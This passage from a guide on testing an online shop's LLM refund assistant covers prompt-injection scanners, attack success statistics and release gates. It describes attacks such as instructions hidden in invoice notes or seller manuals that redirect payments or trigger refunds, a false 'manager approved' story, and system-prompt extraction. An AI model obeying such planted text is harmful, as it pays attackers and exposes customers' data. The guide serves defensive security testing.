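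In Banking Assistant, Promptfoo hid an instruction in the note on an invoice. When a user asked for help paying it, the assistant selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. The test sent no reply, so no payment went out and the oracle recorded no success. A real customer might have noticed the wrong name or confirmed the payment. The shop should script both a refusal and a confirmation, because otherwise its test would end before showing whether the attacker gets paid.

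### What a failed attack means

In 28 of the 46 scenarios, none of the four tools succeeded. Nobody has shown that the applications were vulnerable in those 28 scenarios, so the share of vulnerabilities that the tools together found could be anywhere from 39%, if all 28 can be exploited, to 100%, if none can.

The limit of one planted text per run also made the tools less effective, because they couldn't try a new wording in the same run if the first one failed. A seller who controls a product manual, by contrast, can edit it every day. In the three applications where every attack failed, 13 of the 14 scenarios relied on planted content.

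Each tool also had only three attempts, and an attack that works in a quarter of runs fails three times in a row 42% of the time. Promptfoo's leak of the acquisition memo, for example, must have come from an additional run, possibly with different settings, because none of its three counted runs on that scenario succeeded.

However, the applications ran on small models that are well behind the current ones. Eight used GPT-4.1 mini, while the trading agent and the online shop used Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer model might resist attacks that worked here, although a newer attacking model might also write better ones. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how an assistant built on a current model would do.

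A miss can thus come from a weak tool or a resistant agent. The shop's logs can help it tell which:

- If the assistant never read the planted text, the test didn't happen. The shop should ask a question that brings up the right passage.
- If the assistant read the text and ignored it, the model resisted that wording. The shop should try others.
- If the assistant requested a refund and the refund code rejected it, the attack worked on the model but the permission check stopped it.

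The last of these results is the most reassuring, provided the check covers every refund.

### Checking the code and configuration

Some weaknesses are easier to find by inspecting the application than by attacking it. A *static check* examines code and settings without running the application. It might find an unsafe database command in a tool that no attack prompt reached.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free tool that traces text from a user or a model through the code of an agent's tools to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. The tool also searches for exposed passwords and checks the configuration files of MCP servers for problems such as a missing login, access to too many files or a server from an unverified source. It scanned 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a team can run it on every change.

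On 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 and raised none. Agent Audit's developers also assembled the samples, which probably helped their tool. Agent Audit works best on Python code and follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a flaw that spans two.

It did much worse in an outside test. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026, *AGENTLENS*) ran it on two widely used applications, checked the reports by hand, and confirmed no flaws in Langflow and three in Aider. The false alarms included dummy keys in test files. Their own tool, AgentLens, found 11 flaws in Langflow and 8 in Aider. AgentLens also starts by reading the code, but it then attacks the running agent along each suspicious path and reports only the attacks that cause a real violation. Across five coding agents, it flagged 70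 suspicious paths and confirmed 44 flaws from them, taking about 40 minutes per agent.

The shop can combine the two methods by hand. If testers reviewing the settings find that the refund tool runs under a shop-wide account, they should next request a refund on another test customer's order. The payment records will show whether anything else blocked the refund.

AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read the code of MCP servers and skills, so its results depend on which model the team connects. Yang and colleagues report that, on a benchmark Tencent helped build, the tool caught about 95% or more of the harmful skills with each of nine models. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash but 19% with GPT 5.5.

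AI-Infra-Guard's results on MCP servers were weaker when outsiders checked them. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran version 2.6 on 100 public servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw. They confirmed 70 of its 191 reports, compared with 27 of 141 for Semgrep and 124 of 150 for their own tool. AI-Infra-Guard often mistook ordinary error messages for leaks, but it also found 43 real flaws that their tool had missed. The current version is 4.6.9, so these figures may be out of date.

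Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws, across nine servers, that arise only when tools work together. Neither AI-Infra-Guard nor Semgrep reported any flaws of this kind. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers used only the last tool in each sequence. The refund assistant would have such a flaw if one tool could change an order's delivery date and the refund tool used that date to enforce the 30-day limit. A reviewer who checked each tool separately might miss it.

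Simple rules are also poor at deciding which permissions are excessive. *CatchBench* (2026) compares a rule-based scanner with flagging every permission, on 1,187 agent configurations. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.654 (F1 combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1), and flagging everything scored 0.601. A language model scored slightly higher than the scanner, at 0.695. With only a few tools to review, someone at the shop can check what each tool needs to do, which account it uses and how much money it can move.

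Scanning an unfamiliar server carries a risk. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) notes that the scanner mcp-scan has to start a server before examining it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished. In that study, AI-Infra-Guard was better than mcp-scan at detecting malicious servers, at about $0.50 and ten minutes per scan. Before connecting a third-party server, the shop should scan it on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords or customer data.

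## Turning scan results into a baseline

Suppose 6 of 200 attacks on the refund assistant succeed in March. In May the shop switches to a newer model, scans again and counts 12 successes. The assistant may have become easier to attack, but the scanner's attacks may also have improved, the evaluator may have become stricter, or the increase may be due to chance. The March scan can serve as a baseline only if the shop can tell these explanations apart.

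### What to record

The table adapts two published lists to the refund assistant. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the first, a minimum record for repeating a jailbreak test. The second comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide excludes security testing, but its advice on keeping logs applies just as well here.

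| Part of the record | What to save |
| --- | --- |
| Application | Exact model version and provider, system prompt, version of the code, tool permissions, content filters |
| Data | A snapshot of the help documents, search index, test customers and orders |
| Attacks | The full text of every attack prompt, in order, with the goal and template behind it |
| Scanner | Version, configuration file and the model that writes the attacks |
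| Evaluator | Version, rubric, threshold for a success and error rates on hand-labelled replies |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, login role, session settings, time limit for replies |
| Effort | Attempts per attack, turns per conversation and the rule for stopping early |
| Results | Every reply, verdict, tool call and refund |
| Gaps | Timeouts, login errors, blocked replies and retries, each counted separately |

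Teams are most likely to skimp on the results by keeping only the totals. Without the individual results, the shop can't see which attacks changed outcome between March and May, which is the most useful comparison. Retries matter because an attack that the scanner resends after a timeout has two chances to cause a refund.

Even a complete record may not let the shop recreate the March assistant. Two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities, and a provider can change its configuration in ways that are hard to detect from the totals. It is safer to keep the old version working and scan both versions on the same day.

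The shop can also scan the old version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the test. If two scans of the March version give 6 and 11 successes, the 12 in May looks much less alarming.

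### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the application and how someone attacked it. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. That probability depends on what counts as a success and on the attacker's goals and capabilities.

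The paper sets two conditions for drawing conclusions from comparing ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR measures its own probability accurately. A larger sample doesn't help if either condition fails. For example, no number of patients would justify comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

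Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same mistake in jailbreak research. One study reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, it kept the most harmful-looking of 392 replies from its own method but took only one from the rival. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

Repeating a plain harmful request can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. The Microsoft researchers sent each request 50 times to the small model Llama 2, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts, though that study used a different evaluator.

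The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna, another small model. One rewrites the request, and the other hides it in a story. When rewriting got five separate searches and the story got one reply, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When rewriting got one search and the story got five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%.

Attack prompts can also make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a public collection and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The shop would make the same mistake if it included a request for a refund on day 20, which its rules allow, and counted the refund as a successful attack.

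It can also fail because of the evaluator. In the paper's example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the evaluator's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

### Two versions of the assistant, and two products

The shop can achieve conceptual coherence fairly easily for two versions of the refund assistant by using the same attacks, number of attempts and definition of success. For measurement validity, it should label some replies from both versions, since the evaluator may misclassify replies written in a newer model's style.

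The choice of saved attacks can still bias the comparison. Suppose the shop keeps only the attacks that succeeded in March. Some of them had perhaps a 10% chance of succeeding, so most of those will fail in May even if nothing has changed, and the new version will look safer than the old one. The shop can avoid this by choosing the set before it knows which attacks succeed, or by running the saved set on the old version again.

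Attacks that a scanner refined against the March version also make the new version look safer, because they target the old one's weaknesses. This effect can be large. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The shop therefore needs two comparisons, one with the saved attacks and one in which the scanner searches equally hard for new attacks on each version.

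Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) between two products is much harder. Suppose a supplier advertises an ASR of 2% for its ready-made support assistant, while the shop's own assistant scored 6%. The supplier's rate may be lower because it sent each attack once, used general jailbreaks and tested an assistant that couldn't issue refunds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns against comparing different applications by ASR alone, partly because the attacks have to fit each application's subject.

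A model's ASR depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. VentureBeat also compared what AI companies reported in mid-2026 documents. Anthropic gave results for four settings, with repeated attempts for some of them, while OpenAI gave a single score for one setting and Google gave no injection results.

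The shop could compare the two assistants fairly by connecting both to the same test orders and the same fake payment system, then having the attacker pursue the same goals with the same effort against each. The attack texts can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a fair test of toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

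Comparisons within one scan need the same care. If 8% of attempts to extract an address succeed and 2% of attempts to obtain a refund do, the address attacks may be better, rather than the assistant being worse at protecting addresses.

### What a clean scan rules out

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the ASR is 0%, but the true rate can be higher. With a true rate of *p*, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

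**(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03**

The shop can therefore rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately.

| Independent attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For example, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still fit that result. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate against the same model was 2% after 15 attempts.

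The limit applies only to attacks like those in the scan. The software developer Willison (2026) commented on a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.05% for that test. But he pointed out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

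### What a persistent attacker can achieve

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%**

An ASR of 1% therefore offers little protection when an attempt takes only a chat message. The shop can reduce the risk by limiting attempts. If it passes a customer to a human after five refused refund requests, the chance of a successful attack falls to about 5% per account, although an attacker may be able to open more accounts.

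The formula applies to one particular attack's chance of success, not the average over a whole scan. Suppose one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The ASR is again 1%, but repeating one of the 99 never succeeds, while trying all 100 once always does. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all of them would have worked within 25 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

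It is better to measure repeated attempts directly. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2. In the single-attempt test, their model judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, the judge counted at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests. An informal manual check put the number at about 21. Llama 2 is an old and small model, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a single-attempt test can miss many requests that a model will comply with when they are repeated.

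Repeating an attack also gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success for about 39% of attacks that never work. The shop should check the payment records before it counts a success that appeared only once in 50 tries.

### Whether a rise from 6 to 12 is real

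In the opening example, successes rose from 6 in 200 to 12 in 200, or from 3% to 6%. Suppose the shop used a new random set of attacks in May. The *standard error* measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

**SE = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.021**

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 3 points, so it runs from about −1 to +7 points. The new version could be slightly safer than the old one or much worse. The shop would need about 750 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 6%.

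It can often learn more from the same 200 attacks by running them on both versions and comparing the results attack by attack. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this *paired comparison* whenever two models answer the same questions. It removes the variation that arises because one set of questions happens to be harder than the other. Two cases with identical totals show when it helps:

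| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded on both versions | 6 | 1 |
| Succeeded only on the old version | 0 | 5 |
| Succeeded only on the new version | 6 | 11 |
| **Total, old and new** | **6 and 12** | **6 and 12** |
| 95% interval for the difference | +0.6 to +5.4 points | −0.9 to +6.9 points |

Only attacks that succeed on one version and fail on the other help show which version is weaker. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be as likely to have succeeded on the old version as on the new. In Case A, all six succeeded only on the new version. With equally vulnerable versions, all six would favor the same version about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. In Case B, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen about 21% of the time, and the interval is hardly narrower than it would be if each version had been tested with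 separate attacks. Pairing helps only if the same attacks tend to succeed on both versions.

The shop should also read the six new successes in Case A. If they all involve the same claim about a broken kettle, the shop has found a specific fault to fix.

Sending each attack several times makes the comparison more precise, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. For the same reason, 200 attacks sent five times each give the shop less information than 1,000 different attacks. The shop should average each attack's five results and then compare the 200 averages.

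Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate worse. The shop should test at the temperature it will use for customers. Even at temperature zero, replies can vary because of how the provider batches requests.

The interval also depends on what the shop wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of test questions from its performance on all similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because it also depends on which questions happened to end up in the set. The difference between two versions can therefore be clear on the shop's 200 saved attacks but unclear for refund attacks in general. Performance on refund attacks in general usually matters more, because real attackers won't limit themselves to the saved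 ones.

A scan that covers many kinds of attack will often show a change by chance. If the shop tests eight independent categories at 95% confidence and nothing has changed, there is a 34% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A surprising result in one category is a reason to rerun that category with more attacks.

### Why prompts from one template count for less

The calculations so far assume independent attacks, but many scanners produce dozens of prompts from one template. Twenty messages that all claim to come from a store manager tend to succeed or fail together. If prompts from the same template always had the same outcome, 100 prompts from ten templates would give the shop only ten independent results, and the upper limit after a clean scan would be 26% instead of 3%.

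The usual remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group. Miller calculated it for three tests of language models. In one, which asks 250 maths questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was almost twice the ordinary one. In another, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it was three times the ordinary one. A team that translates its attacks into other languages should expect a similar increase, because a Swahili version of an attack isn't independent of the original.

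Resampling whole templates serves much the same purpose without a formula. If the attacks come from 40 templates, a short program draws 40 templates at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two versions. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this method for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites research that found typical published standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct intervals about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

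The shop can use an existing Python library instead of writing the program itself. *evalci* (2026) describes one that handles both paired and clustered comparisons with methods that are decades old. The library can group the attacks only if the shop has recorded which template each one came from.

### Separate limits for serious and minor failures

An average treats every success alike, so it can improve while the product gets worse:

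| Result of 200 attacks | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rude or off-topic replies | 12 | 2 |
| Unauthorised refunds | 0 | 2 |
| **ASR** | **6%** | **2%** |

The 57% average in CAISI's tests similarly combined tasks with different risks and success rates. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Stealing data rarely worked but would do great damage, while running a malicious program often worked and was also dangerous. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

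The shop can do this by setting a separate limit for each outcome. The percentages below are examples, and the right ones depend on how serious a failure would be.

| Outcome | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| An unauthorised refund goes through | None |
| Another customer's data reaches the attacker | None |
| The assistant requests an unauthorised refund, but the code blocks it | 5% of attempts |
| The assistant is rude or goes off topic | 5% of attempts |

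A limit of "none" means that one confirmed case is enough to fail the version. This needs no statistics, because a single unauthorised refund proves that the fault exists. The version fails even if the refund appeared in only 1 of 3,000 attempts, since an attacker can make 3,000 attempts too.

However, a scan can't prove that the true rate is zero. The shop should therefore decide in advance how many attempts a clean result requires, for example 300 independent ones to rule out rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million attempts, so the shop also needs ordinary code that checks every refund.

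For minor failures, the shop has to decide whether the limit applies to the observed rate or the true rate. With 200 attempts and a limit of 5% on the observed rate, it could accept up to 10 rude replies, but a version with a true rate of 7% would then pass about one time in six. If the shop wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, it can accept only 4. The stricter rule will fail some good versions, which may not be worth it when an apology is enough to make up for a rude reply.

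The shop should write all of this down before the scan, including the number of attempts and how each outcome is defined. Otherwise, if the scan finds 11 rude replies the day before launch, someone will be tempted to reclassify two of them as not rude.

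## How development teams run baseline checks before release

To enforce its limit on unauthorised refunds, the shop needs a routine that runs the scan, shows a person the alarms and blocks the release of any version that fails. 8kSec, a company that sells security training, divides this routine into four stages: scope, probe, evaluate and gate. Its gate fails a build on new findings, so a weakness the team has already accepted needn't block every later release.

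### From a list of harms to a first scan

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how CREX, a start-up whose product turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports, decided what to test. CREX didn't know where to begin. It first wrote down how customers use the product, then asked which failures would matter. It settled on wrong emissions figures, leaks of clients' data, and manipulation by someone who wants a "zero-emission" result. CREX would probably not have found the last of these in a general list of attacks.

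The shop can do the same and give each item on its list a test and a source of evidence.

| What could go wrong | Test | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant pays a refund that breaks the rules | Saved attacks on each refund rule, plus some long conversations | Payment records |
| A doctored manual triggers a refund | An instruction planted through the seller's form | Payment records |
| A customer sees another customer's data | Attempts to reach other people's orders | A search for the invented customers' details |
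| The support page runs a script | garak's probes for attacks through the page | A person reads the replies |
| The assistant turns away an honest customer | Ordinary questions and valid refund requests | Payment records and replies |

The last row is easy to forget because a scanner's attack library doesn't contain honest customers.

A first baseline check can be very small. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a walkthrough on Red Hat's developer site, Aracan (2026) imagines a team that has just released an internal chatbot built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when the security team asks whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks. Aracan suggests using garak to run a prompt injection probe against the model on hardware the team already owns. This takes little preparation, but in the example it happens after release, and scanning the model doesn't test the documents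 and permissions around it.

In one such probe, recorded in AVID (2026), a database of AI weaknesses, garak tried to hijack prompts sent to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and make the model express hatred of humans. The model passed all 256 checks. This result covers only one attack goal on the model alone, so the shop would learn almost nothing from it about refunds.

Incomplete test data can also make an agent scan look reassuring. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) summarises an evaluation of AgentBreaker, garak's test for agents that call tools, on customer support, travel booking and medical records. When AgentBreaker could make ten requests, 84.6% of the agents' tool calls were invalid, compared with 55.8% when it could make 50. Almost all of these calls failed because the attacker had no valid customer or patient ID. When valid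 data came back in the longer runs, the agents broke their policy 79% of the time.

A real attacker has at least one valid order number, from their own purchase, so the shop should give the scanner a few invented customers with realistic orders. Before trusting a low attack success rate (ASR), the shop should also count the tool calls that failed because they lacked an ID.

### From alarms to fixes

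Suppose the first scan raises 40 alarms. Someone at the shop reads each conversation next to its tool calls and the payment records, and finds that 31 alarms are false. The other nine have three causes:

- In five conversations, the customer claimed that a manager had approved a late refund, and the assistant paid.
- In three, the assistant paid a refund on another customer's order.
- In one, it revealed its system prompt.

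Checking the payment records takes longer than trusting the scanner's judge, but the judge can be very inaccurate. In the AgentBreaker evaluation, yes-or-no verdicts from Gemma 4 31B contradicted the database in 668 of 1,237 cases (54%), which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The quickest fix for the manager story is to add an explicit prohibition to the system prompt. IMDA suggests such prohibitions, but warns that fixing one kind of failure may cause another, so the team should rerun the full test set afterwards. For anything that moves money, the shop should change the code instead. The refund function can look up the manager's approval in the database, and it can run under the customer's own login so that it can't access anyone else's order. Both checks work even when a customer's false claim leads the model to request a refund.

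The shop then reruns the same nine attacks, along with new wordings of each and a set of harmless requests. The assistant may still fall for the manager story in four of the five conversations and request the refund, but the code now rejects it. The payment records then show that no refund was paid, but the assistant might still tell the customer that one is coming. The shop has to correct that reply too, because a customer who was promised a refund will complain when it doesn't arrive.

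That leaves the system prompt, which contains no passwords or secret rules, so the shop can reasonably accept that customers may read it. The shop should record this decision where the next tester will find it.

| Accepted risk | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | A customer can get the assistant to reveal its system prompt |
| Reason for accepting it | The prompt contains no passwords, secret rules or customer data |
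| What would change the decision | Anyone adds confidential text to the prompt |
| Person responsible | Head of customer support |
| Next review | In six months, or when the prompt changes |

Teams tend to forget accepted findings that have no review date. A later developer might add a discount code to the prompt without knowing that customers can read it.

The gate can be a short script that compares the results with the written limits. It should stop the release when a result breaks a limit or is missing. If a manager decides to release the assistant anyway, the shop should record who decided and why.

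### What to run on each change, each night and before release

The shop doesn't have the resources to run a full scan after every minor edit, such as a spelling correction. It can run a small set of regression tests on every change and save the resource-intensive attacks for the changes most likely to matter. The sizes below are examples.

| When | What runs | What happens on a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
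| Every code change | 20 past attacks, three times each, and 10 harmless requests | The change doesn't go in |
| Every night | The relevant garak probes and more repeats of the past attacks | Someone reads the alarms in the morning |
| Before each release | The full scan, with planted manuals, new attacks and conversations | The release waits |
| After a change of model, system prompt or tools | The full scan on the old and new versions | The old version stays in use |
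| After a real incident | The attack that worked, on the repaired version | The repair isn't finished |

The 70 messages in the first row take just under six minutes at five seconds per answer. HelpMeTest's *LLM Red-Teaming with Garak*, a testing vendor's guide, similarly recommends running only a few probes on each change, to stay below ten minutes, and the full suite at night. A full garak suite can send 80,000 requests, so the shop would do better to choose the relevant probes for the nightly run too. The Promptfoo scan described earlier sends up to 480 messages, so running it every night would take up to 14,400 requests a month, which is over the free plan's limit of 10,000.

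The small set needs a reliable evaluator. Twenty attacks with three attempts each give the evaluator 60 chances to raise a false alarm. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will stop about 45% of code changes (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and developers won't put up with that for long. So the shop should build this set from attacks whose success can be checked against the payment records, and leave subtler judgements to the nightly scan, where a person reads the alarms.

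Three attempts can also miss an attack that works only occasionally, which is why the nightly run repeats the same attacks more often.

The security blog 0x4d31 puts manual testing before any of this, an order it credits to Microsoft's AI red team. People first look for attacks that fit the application, and the team then turns what they found into automated tests that run on a regular schedule and whenever the code or model changes. This order makes sense for the refund assistant, because a colleague who knows how customers argue about refunds may think of stories that a scanner's developers might not.

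Many tools let a team describe a scan in a file that it stores with its code. The following is a shortened part of a garak job from Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, with invented addresses and model names:

```json
{
  "id": "intents",
  "provider_id": "garak-kfp",
  "parameters": {
    "intents_models": {
      "judge": {
        "url": "https://judge.shop.example/v1",
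        "name": "judge-model"
      },
      "sdg": {
        "url": "https://writer.shop.example/v1",
        "name": "hosted_vllm/writer-model"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `judge` model evaluates the replies, and the `sdg` (synthetic data generation) model generates test data. Either model can affect the results, so the shop should review edits to this file as carefully as edits to the assistant.

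Before the first run, someone has to set up both extra models, a pipeline server, file storage and the login details for each. After that, a team can start the whole process each time with a single API call (one request from another program), according to Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming*.

A new model warrants the full scan because models can differ a great deal. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, sent several models 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model was under 16% and the best two were under 1%. These results show that switching to a cheaper model could undo much of the shop's earlier work, though they don't show which model it should choose, because the prompts had nothing to do with refunds.

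Fox (2025), a software developer, describes on her blog how she tested such a switch on a sample application that answers questions about a fictional outdoor store's products. She chose an application that searches a database because she suspected that the added product text might interfere with the model's safety training and filters. The application used GPT-4o mini by default but could connect to other models, so she ran the same scan on several. She was right to keep the rest of the application fixed, because any difference in results then comes from the model or from chance. However, her application was a demonstration, with no customers waiting for a release.

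### Singapore's Starter Kit and Project Moonshot

IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026, after a pilot with more than 30 companies and a consultation that drew comments from more than 60. The guidelines are voluntary and cover five risks. For some of these risks, IMDA lists "core benchmarks", ready-made sets of test prompts that a team can use or adapt. The table gives their status at publication.

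| Risk | In the refund assistant | Core benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It quotes a 60-day return window | Sets on Singapore's facts and law and on facts about Southeast Asia, all in development |
| Bias in decision making | It refuses customers with foreign names more often | None, because fairness depends on the application |
| Undesirable content | It insults a customer | AILuminate for Western standards; sets for Singapore and Southeast Asia in development |
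| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's address | None, because the data differs in every application |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A line in a manual triggers a refund | CyberSecEval 4, PINT and BIPIA, with another set in development |

The team first identifies the relevant risks and sets a passing mark for each, then runs the tests, and finally analyses the failures and decides what to do about them. It tests the finished application's output before testing the components. A tester can examine a filter by itself, or run the application with and without it. If the refund assistant resists an attack only when the input filter is on, the shop knows that the filter stopped the attack and that a wording that gets past the filter would probably succeed.

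IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are sensible for a first look, though 50 clean results are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 6%. IMDA also states that finding a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, which is much too low. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

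IMDA advises teams to set the passing mark before the test but lets them adjust it afterwards if they document the evidence. For example, a team might relax the mark for failures that another safeguard already contains. This is reasonable in principle, but a team with a deadline could easily lower the mark just to pass. The organization could require someone who isn't responsible for the deadline to approve any change.

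Teams are also advised to set stricter "hard gates" for failures so serious that even one is unacceptable, whatever the average. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a hard gate with an ordinary limit. By default, an application passes if it answers at least 95% of the test prompts safely, so an agency that used all 1,600 prompts could pass with 80 unsafe replies. However, a single reply that could seriously mislead citizens would still require an investigation.

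Project Moonshot is the open-source software toolkit for the Starter Kit. IMDA launched it, and IMDA's subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, has developed it further. A team can use it to run benchmarks and red teaming, with an evaluator already matched to each set of prompts. The foundation is gradually adding the tests that the Starter Kit recommends.

In January, two of the core benchmarks were available in Moonshot: AILuminate and the prompt injection part of CyberSecEval 4. AILuminate would help the shop test for offensive replies. IMDA warns that the CyberSecEval part can't test a finished application as it stands, because it works by altering the system prompt. BIPIA, which hides instructions in web pages and documents, comes closer to the doctored manual attack, but a team had to get it from GitHub. The shop would have to write its own tests for data leakage and refunds whichever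 toolkit it chose.

### What the pilots found

The pilot began in February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025), and paired companies that had an application with companies that test them. The pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, starts by explaining why whole applications need testing: the acceptable level of error depends on the use, and connecting a model to existing data and systems adds places where something can fail. The kit describes three security tests from the pilot:

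- Changi Airport's customer service chatbot faced an automated attacker from Prism Eval, which rewrote its prompts according to how unsafe the replies were.
- Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots, wrote 68 questions on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 hostile prompts and combined these with ten attack techniques.
- CheckMate, a volunteer service on WhatsApp that checks possible scams, went through the widest range of tests. Advai used 300 prompts from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, among others, and people wrote another 386 for this application.

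CheckMate's test supports the case for writing one's own attacks. The public benchmarks gave a quick overview, but IMDA reports that prompts written for the application were essential for finding its specific weaknesses. The same applies to the refund assistant, since no public benchmark covers its 30-day limit.

The other two tests mostly checked what the chatbots would say. Prism Eval's six categories, for example, included hate, violence and illegal activities. That focus suits a chatbot that only answers questions, but it would be a poor model for the refund assistant, where the greater danger is a payment it shouldn't make. Fourtitude's 680 prompts were variations generated from 68 questions, so they are worth fewer than 680 independent tests. IMDA's accounts of the three tests contain no attack success rates, so they are more useful as examples of method than as evidence of how secure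 such chatbots are.

The January kit left agents for later work. On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a second kit to cover them. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes it as an extension of the first. The new kit covers whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. The shop needs the first kit to test what its refund assistant tells customers, and the second to test what the assistant does with their orders, such as issuing refunds.

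### How widely teams test

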